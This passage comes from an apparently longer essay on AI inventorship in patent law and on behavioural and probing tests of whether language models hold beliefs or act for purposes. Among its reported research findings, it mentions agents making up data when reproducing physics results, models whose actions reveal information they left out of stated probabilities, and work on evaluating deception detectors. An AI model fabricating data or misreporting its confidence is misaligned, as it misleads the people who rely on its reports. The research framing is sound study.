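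Under the 2025 guidance, only the chemist can have conceived the compound. Before she read the model's reply, she had a goal, but the Patent Office's appeal board held in *Ex parte Smernoff* (1982) that proposing a problem is not enough to make someone an inventor. After she read it, she knew the compound's structure, how to make it and what it was for. The Patent Office asks whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", and she meets that test if it is read literally. But she had that knowledge only because the model had given it to her. If a colleague had sent her the same message, the colleague would be the inventor.

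In *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, Jorge Goldstein and David Holman (2026) describe two older cases that differed on whether the person who identified an active compound was its inventor. In *MacMillan v. Moffett*, MacMillan had screened compounds and was the first to confirm that a particular one was active, but he was not its inventor because Moffett had already conceived of its structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had conceived of the active compound beforehand, so the researcher who picked it out from several was the inventor.

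The chemist's lawyer would cite *Bergendahl* and argue that a tool cannot conceive anything, so nobody had the idea before she did. A competitor's lawyer would cite *MacMillan* and argue that the idea was complete before she saw it. Which argument is right depends on whether the model's reply counts as an earlier conception, and the Patent Office has declined to analyse AI contributions in that way. The Office would probably grant the patent, because it presumes that an application names the right inventors, but a court might later find that no human had conceived the compound.

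Goldstein and Holman call this a trap. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, on 2 April 2026, the Federal Circuit held that a patent listing the wrong inventors is invalid if nobody can correct the list. The owner had left out a human co-inventor who could not later be found. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that the dispute was over railings, and it did not involve AI. But a patent owner can never add an AI system to the list, so Goldstein and Holman fear that a court could treat its contribution as a defect that nobody can correct. They want Congress to let the owners of inventions apply for patents without naming inventors.

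A court's finding that no human conceived the compound would not rule out that something in the process amounted to a definite idea of it. Before the compound existed, the model's reply described a definite solution, tied to a use, that a skilled chemist could follow. Those are the outward signs of conception, unless the model copied the structure or software picked it from thousands of candidates.

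Real cases are often less clear. Goldstein and Holman describe a 2025 project in which generative models produced nearly 30 million candidate antibiotics. Filters and perhaps human choices reduced these to 22, which the researchers made and tested. One of them, DN1, was highly active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers did not know DN1's structure before the software generated it, and the software may have had no idea of DN1's use beyond the filters that people had set. If so, neither the researchers nor the software conceived of DN1 beforehand.

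In another of Goldstein and Holman's examples, researchers identified a signalling protein called TNF as a target for treating a rare disorder, idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease. In parallel, an AI system ranked approved drugs as treatments for the disease and put adalimumab first. A patient who took it went into long-term remission. Goldstein and Holman stress that the AI system chose from about 24,000 products. But adalimumab is one of only a handful of drugs that work by blocking TNF, so a doctor who knew the target would have had a short list to choose from. The figure of 24,000 therefore exaggerates how much of the idea came from the AI system.

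### Functional conception and the case for human inventors

Some scholars want the law to recognize AI's part in inventing. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that AI systems that act on their own may "functionally conceive" inventions when they generate new solutions that meet the other requirements for a patent, such as being useful and not obvious.

This is a poor test of understanding because it depends only on the output. The program that designed the satellite antenna might well have functionally conceived it, even though it had no definite idea of the antenna beforehand.

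The proposal makes more sense as a way of assigning credit. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that human and machine contributions are often impossible to separate. In those cases, they would treat the contributions as equivalent and name as inventor the person who organised the work and made the invention, even if the AI system supplied the crucial insight. They say this does not give machines the same moral status as people. They also think that today's research agents choose the means while the user sets the purpose. They may be right, but a system can understand a purpose that somebody else has set.

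Supporters of a human-only rule usually argue from incentives. Patents exist to encourage people to invent and to publish what they find, and American Action Forum's *Is AI an Inventor Under Patent Law* points out that AI does not necessarily respond to such incentives. This is a good reason not to give a patent to a machine, but a weaker reason to refuse one to the company that paid for the machine, because the company does respond to them.

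Ownership is also difficult because a machine cannot own anything or sign a transfer. In the United States, the rights in an invention normally begin with its human inventor, who can transfer them to an employer. Thaler argued in Britain that owning DABUS entitled him to the patents, and he lost. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) rightly treats ownership and inventorship as separate questions. A legislature could decide who owns an AI system's inventions without calling the system an inventor.

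Accountability is also an issue. Human inventors normally sign an oath, and people left off a patent can go to court to have their names added. Shchetynin and colleagues note that an AI system cannot complain about being left out, which removes one of the usual checks on false claims of inventorship. Blaszczyk adds that patent law is a bargain between an inventor and the inventor's society, and he sees no place in it for a machine. None of these arguments rules out that a model understood exactly what its compound was for.

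### A proposal to create test cases

The DABUS cases are of little help in deciding how much a person must contribute, because Thaler said no person had contributed enough. Most of the courts did not consider whether a human and an AI system could be joint inventors, or whether Thaler could have obtained his patents by naming himself as the inventor.

Shchetynin and colleagues therefore propose an experiment to create the missing case law. Companies, universities, public bodies and individuals would select inventions that represent how people now use AI and put them through the patent system to obtain rulings. The researchers hope to learn which methods of measuring the human contribution work best, and whether patent offices and industry judge it the same way.

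Such rulings would show how officials divide credit, not whether a model understood anything. The records could be more useful, because complete prompts, replies and dates for a set of real inventions would let investigators check what each model had proposed before a person intervened. Most countries do not require applicants to disclose how they arrived at an invention.

### What to borrow from the law

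The tests of conception and appreciation concern what was in a particular maker's mind, so an investigator can apply them to a model. The 2024 guidance adds the caution that noticing something's value is less impressive when that value is apparent to everyone.

Other rules only decide who gets the rights. These include the requirement that inventors be human, the inventor's oath, the presumption in favour of the people named on the form, and the rules on joint inventors. In *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), the Federal Circuit recognised three joint inventors, although in Patently-O's view only one of them had actually conceived the invention. The other two had supplied data and analysis that led to it. Conversely, an expert who reads a patent may understand the invention better than its inventor does but has no claim to it. Matthieu Queloz, the philosopher who wrote with Beckmann about indicators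 of understanding, argues in a talk abstract that the concept of an inventor serves several functions and that we should now separate them. Queloz would neither extend inventorship to AI nor keep a hollow requirement of human intellectual work.

Even the conception test may not be purely about minds. Durrani argues in *Before Invention* that its emphasis on mental work was designed to exclude the labour of experiment. If he is right, the test undervalues people who come to understand a thing by working with it, and it could undervalue models that do the same. A model that learns from repeated experiments what its compound is good for may understand that purpose as well as a model that wrote it down in advance.

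## Testing from behaviour what a model believes about its output

A model may leave no written plan and still act as if it knows what its design is for. An investigator can test for this by asking it many different questions about the design and seeing whether the answers fit together. If they fit well enough, that is at least evidence that the model has a belief about the design's purpose, and interpretationists hold that having the belief consists of nothing more than this fit.

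### Inferring a belief from some answers and predicting the rest

If a doctor thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, we expect her to recommend a screening test and to accept a bet on the diagnosis at good odds. Smolin and Wilder looked for the same pattern in language models. They assumed that all of a model's answers about a case depend on one hidden number between 0 and 1, z, which represents the strength of the model's belief. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

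The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the first, a model read a patient's health profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a survey experiment and predicted whether the first of two versions would produce the higher average response.

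Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, and two asked the model to choose from five options, such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One of these simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 also indicated how sure the model should be before acting. Four gave a threshold, such as screening anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of having the disease. Four offered a bet, and four described how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

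Offering a model a bet on whether a patient is ill and asking it whether to screen the patient are different ways of asking for the same decision. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the chance of illness is above a third. Screening is also worthwhile above a third if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a false alarm.

To predict a decision of this kind, Smolin and Wilder used the equation

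logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. The number α measures a general readiness to act, and β measures how strongly the choice depends on the gap between the belief and the threshold.

Suppose that z is 0.7, τ is one third, α is 0 and β is 2. The logit of z is about 0.85 and the logit of τ is about −0.69. The difference is 1.54, and multiplying it by β gives 3.08. This corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1, so the model should act about 96 per cent of the time. If z were 0.2, it should act only 20 per cent of the time. If z were 0.7 but β were only 0.5, it should act 68 per cent of the time, because its choices would depend less on its belief.

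### How well the predictions worked

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

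In a harder version of the test, the researchers fitted the equation to two domains and two ways of posing the decision, then used it to make predictions for the third domain and the third way. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models. This is better evidence of a shared belief than a good fit within one domain, because the researchers had not adjusted the equation to the new prompts.

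Weaker models were inconsistent, often needing to be surer before accepting a bet than before making the equivalent decision with a stated threshold. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency. For the best of them, the one probability the model stated as a number achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all its other answers combined. An investigator with little time could therefore start by asking a capable model for a probability.

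Coherent answers can still be wrong. A model that always expected the heaviest bracket to hold might give bets, choices and probabilities that all agreed, yet lose most of its bets. A ten-line program could also pass the test by calculating a probability from a stress figure and comparing it with the threshold. The program could answer only that narrow question, so an investigator also needs to ask a wide range of questions.

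### Adapting the method to a design

An engineer could adapt Smolin and Wilder's method to designs, which they did not study. Suppose she wants to test whether a model believes "this bracket will hold the pump for ten years." She prepares 200 variants of the model's bracket, some of them faulty. She asks each question about them in a separate copy of the conversation in which the model designed the original, so that one answer cannot influence the next. She uses that conversation because a fresh copy of the model might judge the brackets differently.

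She asks for a probability and then for three decisions, stating the penalties each time. With the same α and β as before, a model whose z is 0.7 should answer as follows.

| Decision | Stated stakes | Belief needed | Predicted chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet that the bracket will hold? | Win 1 point or lose 2 | 0.67 | 58% |
| Install it without a load test? | A test costs 1, a failure 5 | 0.8 | 25% |
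| Keep the rib instead of replacing it? | A new rib costs 1, a failure 10 | 0.9 | 6% |

We can work out the needed belief from the costs. If a new rib costs 1 and would certainly prevent a failure that costs 10, keeping the old one makes sense only if the model believes the chance of failure is below a tenth. The second row similarly assumes that a load test would catch any bad bracket.

If the engineer asked whether to test the bracket, a sensible model would say yes when it was unsure and no when it was confident either way. The equation would fit these answers badly because it assumes that the chance of a yes only rises or only falls as the belief gets stronger. Asking whether to install the bracket without a test avoids this problem.

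The engineer should then repeat the exercise with another function, such as cooling the pump's motor. If one hidden number predicts both sets of answers, the model may have only a general opinion of how good each bracket is. If predicting them takes two numbers, one that falls when she weakens the rib and another that falls when she removes the fin, the model has separate beliefs about the two functions. She also has to test some of the brackets to find out whether those beliefs are true.

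### Stating a purpose and using it

Most models asked what the rib is for will write that it stops the arm bending. That answer is weak evidence, because models can often define a thing correctly and then fail to use the definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened with seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including analogy and the sunk cost fallacy.

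The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Whenever a model did so, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, generate new ones that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing. The classification figure is on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so 0.55 means the models answered wrongly about 28 per cent of the time.

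GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to produce the rhymes, but when asked, it recognised that its words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages. They argue that a good definition is strong evidence that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus. A model may go wrong in ways that no person would, so questions that reveal human misunderstandings may not reveal the model's.

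*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, replies that students often memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the researchers did not give people the same tasks. Both criticisms are fair, and the first is a reason to distrust bare definitions from people too. The post also objects to the scale and halves all three failure rates. Halving is right for classification, but the researchers had doubled only that rate, so the post's figure of 20 per cent for generating and editing is too low. Even with the halved rates, the post's author regarded the results as some evidence that models are bad at generalising.

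Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. But consistency did not guarantee correct use of a concept. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, compared with 36 per cent for V3.

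### Results on newer models

All of those models are now old. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar test on five newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, though later models have since overtaken them. The test used the ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

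In the usual format, the models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles. They then had to use each rule in five other ways: write a program that carried it out, judge whether five pairs followed it, make a new pair, repair a damaged pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The models passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles.

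Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each of the five tests would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The cases in which a model's program solved all of a puzzle's original examples are more informative, because there the model had apparently stated the rule correctly. The paper's counts, pooled across all five models, show that in these cases the models still misjudged about 7 per cent of the pairs, got about 16 per cent of their own new pairs wrong, and failed about 10 per cent of the puzzles that they had to work backwards.

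Beger and colleagues emphasise instead that when the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program should almost always disagree with a wrong answer. The figure does show, though, that most of the mistakes did not come from consistently applying a slightly wrong rule.

The gap between stating and using a rule looks smaller here than in the 2025 results, but the tasks are too different to measure progress. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models passed all five tests only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might raise their scores, because Claude's score on the public puzzles fell from 38 to 22 per cent when the researchers removed its thinking budget.

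Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest puzzles in the usual format, but it passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, which had solved more puzzles. A system that produces a working bracket more often than another may therefore be worse at recognising, repairing or explaining one.

A system can understand an idea and still fail to use it, just as an engineer who knows what a bracket is for can make a mistake in a stress calculation. *PRBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of physics papers. The agents often understood the method and wrote complete code but got the wrong numbers, and in some cases they made up data.

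Tasks that require little besides a grasp of the output's purpose make better tests. An engineer could show the model two brackets that differ only in where a rib sits and ask which will bend, or give it a bracket with the rib under the wrong bolt and ask it to fix the problem. She should check the answers with a stress calculation or a real load, not by asking the model to grade its own answers.

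### When the goal is also unknown

Suppose the model replaces the rib with a thicker one. If its goal is to keep the pump up, it probably believes the old rib was too weak. If its goal is to please a user who complained about flimsy designs, it may believe the old rib was fine. Because different combinations of belief and goal can produce the same action, an observer must know one to infer the other. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

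Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants something like food or safety, and we can often make similar assumptions about people. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* gives the example of someone who keeps investing in the S&P stock index. Because we assume they want to make money, we infer that they expect the index to rise. With a language model, we may be uncertain about both the belief and the goal.

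Smith and colleagues add that a model's beliefs change easily with context. A prompt describing an imaginary situation may change what the model believes, or it may only make it role-play. In ordinary conversation, there is also no clear difference between what a model says and what it does. They suggest that models which take actions, such as coding agents, may give better evidence. The engineer could give the model a real budget for load tests and see which brackets it spends it on.

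The same problem appears in Smolin and Wilder's equation. A 96 per cent chance of acting fits a model with a z of 0.7 and an α of 0. It fits equally well a less confident model that is readier to act, with a z of 0.5 and an α of about 1.7. Offering the model more bets on the same bracket would not distinguish the two, because the equation always adds α to β × logit(z). To separate them, Smolin and Wilder treat the probability that the model states as a noisy reading of z. They also supply the goal by writing the threshold or the costs into the prompt.

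The method therefore assumes that the model gives roughly honest probabilities and adopts the goal in the prompt. If a model always exaggerated its confidence in its own brackets, the inferred belief would be too high even if the predictions were excellent.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a model's stated probabilities without assuming it has a particular goal. If a stated probability sums up everything the model knows about an outcome, its actions should reveal nothing further about that outcome. Suppose the model gives each of 100 brackets a 60 per cent chance of holding. It approves 50 of them, of which 40 hold, and rejects the other 50, of which only 20 hold. The stated probability is right on average, but the choices show that, whatever its goal, the model had information about the brackets that it left out of the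 60 per cent.

A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues add another. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the event happens. They also have to assume limits on the model's goals. If its preferences could change with every bracket, an observer could explain any choice by supposing that the model preferred it for that bracket.

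Researchers applied these tests to diagnostic tasks in four medical settings. The models' decisions contained some information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities did not, but for the strongest models there was little of this extra information. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask a model how sure it is. But passing both tests shows only that a model's stated beliefs fit its actions under some goal, not which goal it has.

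Even when the goal is known, the exact content of a belief can be unclear. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. This person may believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which of these they believe.

A bet on a bracket can leave unclear whether the model believes the bracket will hold the pump or only that it will pass the stress calculation. Both beliefs lead to the same bet until the engineer finds a bracket that passes the calculation but will crack when the motor vibrates. If the model predicts that this bracket will pass but refuses to bet that it will hold the pump, the model has distinguished the purpose from the test.

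### Whether prediction is enough

In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder concedes that one can explain any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. He therefore judges a system against what a rational agent in its position ought to believe, although people don't fully meet that standard either.

Smolin and Wilder reply to sceptics who still won't call the hidden number a "belief" that its predictions are useful whatever we call it. For example, deceiving somebody means knowingly misleading them, so a test for deception makes little sense unless something like a belief predicts what a model does. They also point out that the hidden number predicted decisions in new domains and in response to new kinds of prompt, which is more than an ordinary statistical predictor offers. Wilder thinks we also need to know if attributing beliefs to models doesn't help us predict what they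 do, because many of our intuitive ways of reasoning about them will then fail.

This reply seems good enough for the engineer's purposes. If the model gives a bracket a 70 per cent chance of holding, she needs to know whether it will test, install and repair the bracket in line with that estimate, and she can find that out without settling what a belief is. But Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions, so she has less reason to expect the same consistency from a model that works on a design for weeks.

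## Testing whether a model acts for a purpose

A model may believe that a rib stops a bracket's arm from bending, and bet sensibly on that belief, but have added the rib only because most brackets in its training data have one. To find out whether the purpose influenced the design, an engineer can change what the purpose requires and see whether the design changes too.

### Changing what the purpose requires

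This test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit will change them if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

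In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the mouse slips the wrong way one time in four, so choosing right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter can put the cheese mostly on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. After either change, a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change should choose left.

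Some systems adapt to changes only with human help. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep working as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, the bracket optimiser won't account for a soft plaster wall until the engineer rewrites the score, whereas she can just tell a language model about the plaster.

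To test whether a model designs a pump bracket with its purpose in mind, a tester should change one fact at a time, in fresh conversations, without saying which part of the design it affects. If the pump will stand by the sea, the model should choose a different metal. If the pump will stand on the floor and the bracket only has to stop it tipping over, the bracket may not need its rib. If the pump is blue instead of green, the design should stay the same. The tester should also run each version several times.

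Tests should include cases where a feature of the output is no longer needed. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss a question that many chatbots got wrong, which is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. A model that says "drive" may have taken into account that the car has to be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving. Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes these explanations, because the sensible answer is then to walk.

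The researchers wrote 100 such pairs and gave them to ten models. In one pair, the object is a couch in the first version and a lamp in the second, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. Claude Opus 4.6 always took the precaution when it was needed, but also took it 18 per cent of the time when it wasn't. The figures were 92 and 31 per cent for GPT-5.4, and about 96 and 10 per cent for human raters. The human figures look better than they should because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs. Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the method is still useful because Claude would have seemed perfect if tested only on the first question in each pair.

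A model can also detect a change and fail to act on it. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested fast models that pick an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. They edited one entry in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. The models answered almost every question about the edited record correctly, but switched actions in only 22 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When told outright that a cooking game's rules differed from the usual ones, most of the models followed the new rules about 90 per cent of the time or more.

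The result therefore depends on how the engineer announces a change. Telling the model to use stainless steel tests only whether it follows instructions. If she instead says that the pump will stand on a pier, the model has to work out how that location affects the metal, so a suitable design change is better evidence that the purpose guided the model. If the design stays the same, she should ask separately whether piers are bad for ordinary steel, because the model may know this but not have used it.

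### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's interpretationist approach to goals into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness.

An investigator first chooses a decision and an outcome the agent might want. She then works out how an agent that wanted this outcome would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, assuming as little else about it as possible. Finally, she picks the level whose predictions best match what the agent does and calculates how much better those predictions are than random guessing.

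Suppose a mouse in a two-way maze sees cheese on the left or the right, equally often, and goes to the cheese side 90 per cent of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the predicted chance of choosing the cheese side is

e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures competence. A β of 0 gives a coin toss, and a very large β gives a mouse that almost never errs. The best fit here is a β of about 1.1, which predicts the cheese side 90 per cent of the time. Random guessing gives each side a probability of 0.5. The average advantage of the goal-based prediction, in bits, is

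0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53

A mouse that chose by tossing a coin would score 0, and one that always found the cheese would score 1. The score measures evidence, which adds up over repeated decisions. If the mouse finds the cheese on nine trips out of ten, the goal-based prediction makes that sequence of choices about 40 times as probable as coin tossing does.

The score depends on how much the situation varies. A mouse that always turns right would score 0 in this maze, but it would score a full bit if the cheese were always on the right. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In an experiment with a simulated agent on a grid, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to as many as four, and the agent's score for reaching it fell. Reaching a target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to if many different routes lead there.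 Similarly, an engineer learns little from seeing a bracket hold a very light pump, since almost any bracket would.

Choosing which outcome to score is the hardest part. Any fixed behaviour fits the goal of producing that behaviour, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. An engineer should instead score the consequences of a design. She could give a model many jobs, half by the sea and half in dry rooms, with a budget that makes stainless steel the wrong choice in the dry rooms. If the model chose the right metal 90 per cent of the time, it would score 0.53 bits per job.

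A system can score highly with very little understanding. For example, an optimiser with a corrosion term in its scoring rule could score the full bit. The measure also ignores direction, so a mouse that avoided the cheese 90 per cent of the time would score 0.53 as well.

### Telling unwillingness from inability

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first testing the skills that a task requires and then predicting how well the model would do if it used them fully. Their measure is

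(actual result − random result) / (predicted result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, so it needs several to get a good estimate. The researchers also had each model separately estimate the height of one block, and used its errors there to simulate the towers it should be able to build.

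Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 18 and the model's real towers average 17. The model then scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from early 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

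A low score does not prove that a model is lazy. The researchers note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which could compete with the goal in the prompt. The method also assumes that the model can see how the smaller skills contribute to the larger task. This assumption seems fair for block towers, because the researchers' logs showed that the models nearly always knew what to do, but it may not be fair for a bracket. A model that can calculate corrosion when asked, but doesn't do so for a bracket on a pier, may not have realised that the purpose calls for it, which would be a failure of understanding rather than effort.

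*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports many failures that look like this. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 objected and refused to go along in 55 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45 per cent. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed. They also went back to cases in which a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When asked again without the original task, the models could often supply the relevant common sense.

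### A key without a door

The most detailed study of whether a language model acts for a purpose combines behavioural tests with analysis of the model's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights are public. The model saw an entire maze drawn in text characters, so hidden walls could not explain a bad move. It had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

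The researchers compared the model's moves with the shortest routes. It did well in small or open mazes and worse in larger or more crowded ones. In mazes 7 squares wide, 97 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent in mazes 15 squares wide. Reflecting or rotating the mazes, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to where the goal was rather than just following a learned habit such as moving right.

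The next experiment added a key. In the first version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch the key to open it. It did so in all 100 trials, and nearly 99 per cent of its moves were the best available. Taken alone, this result suggests that the model knew what the key was for.

In the second version, the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. Any detour to fetch it went against the instruction to use as few steps as possible. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of trials. It made few bad moves, but 75 per cent of them took it towards the key.

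The third version had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model took the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of trials, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key.

### What the useless key shows

In the maze with the door, a model that fetches keys because they open doors behaves the same as one that fetches keys because games reward it. Removing the door is the only way to tell them apart. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt. A learned association between an object and its usual use can therefore look like an understanding of what the object is for in the current task.

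The association did not control the model completely. The model left the key alone in 83 per cent of trials without a door, so the door's absence made a large difference. *The Model Says Walk* found a similar mixture of influences in seven open models, including GPT-OSS-20B. When the researchers varied the distance to the car wash and made the models answer without reasoning, six of the seven preferred walking for short distances and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to have the car at the car wash pushed them towards driving, but it was only one of several influences.

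The two-route maze is weaker evidence than the maze without a door, because picking up a key just in case can be reasonable when there is no penalty for it, and a person might do the same. It is harder to justify taking a useless key after being told to be quick, as the model did in 17 per cent of trials.

Training may not be the whole explanation, either. The prompt for all three mazes explained how keys and doors work and included a note, marked as important, that the model had to pick up the key before it could open the door. That note may have contributed to the model's tendency to fetch the key. One way to find out would be to make a spoon open the door and leave a useless key nearby. If the model ignored the key and fetched the spoon, it would be responding to the object's function in this maze. If it fetched both, the word "key" would be influencing it regardless of the object's function.

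The engineer can run the same kind of test on the rib. She asks for a bracket that only stops a floor-standing pump from tipping over, and sets a weight limit strict enough that adding an unnecessary rib would mean thinning the rest of the bracket. If the model includes the rib anyway, it was probably drawing what brackets usually look like. She could also ask for an odd support that has no standard form or usual use for the model to rely on.

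### What the probes recovered

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a representation of the maze inside the model. They recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason about a move and just after it finished, and trained probes to predict from them what was on each square: the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. These mazes had no keys, so the probes could not show what purpose the model assigned to a key.

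Before the model reasoned, the better probe identified around 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, identified only 39 per cent on mazes 11 squares wide, so the activations contained the information but not in a simple form. The better probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, but its best guess for each was on average less than two squares out, even in the largest mazes. After the model reasoned, the better probe's accuracy fell to about 60 per cent.

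The researchers then tested whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its own map of the maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent were right on the map that the probe recovered. Some of the model's errors may therefore have come from a mistaken belief about where things were rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Beliefs and goals are hard to infer together from behaviour, and reading the beliefs from the activations is a promising way to address this problem. But with only four possible moves, some matches would occur by chance. On average, the model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the recovered map, which suggests that the probe missed information that the model used.

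A second set of probes tried to recover the model's plan by predicting its next ten moves together. The best of these probes predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activations after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guesses. The earlier activations were more useful for longer stretches, giving the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guesses. But routes often run straight for several squares, so beating random guesses is not very hard. The model seems to have had a rough idea of the route at first and then concentrated on its next step. It had usually settled on that step by the time it finished reasoning, so it is unsurprising that the probes could predict it.

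Finally, the researchers tested whether these activations affected what the model did. They took activations from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into the model at a single layer (one stage of its computation). This never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying them at every layer at once did. The model clearly used information about the maze, but this experiment does not show that it used the particular activations the probes had read.

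### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is about how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. We can always add another detail to the description, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit every version.

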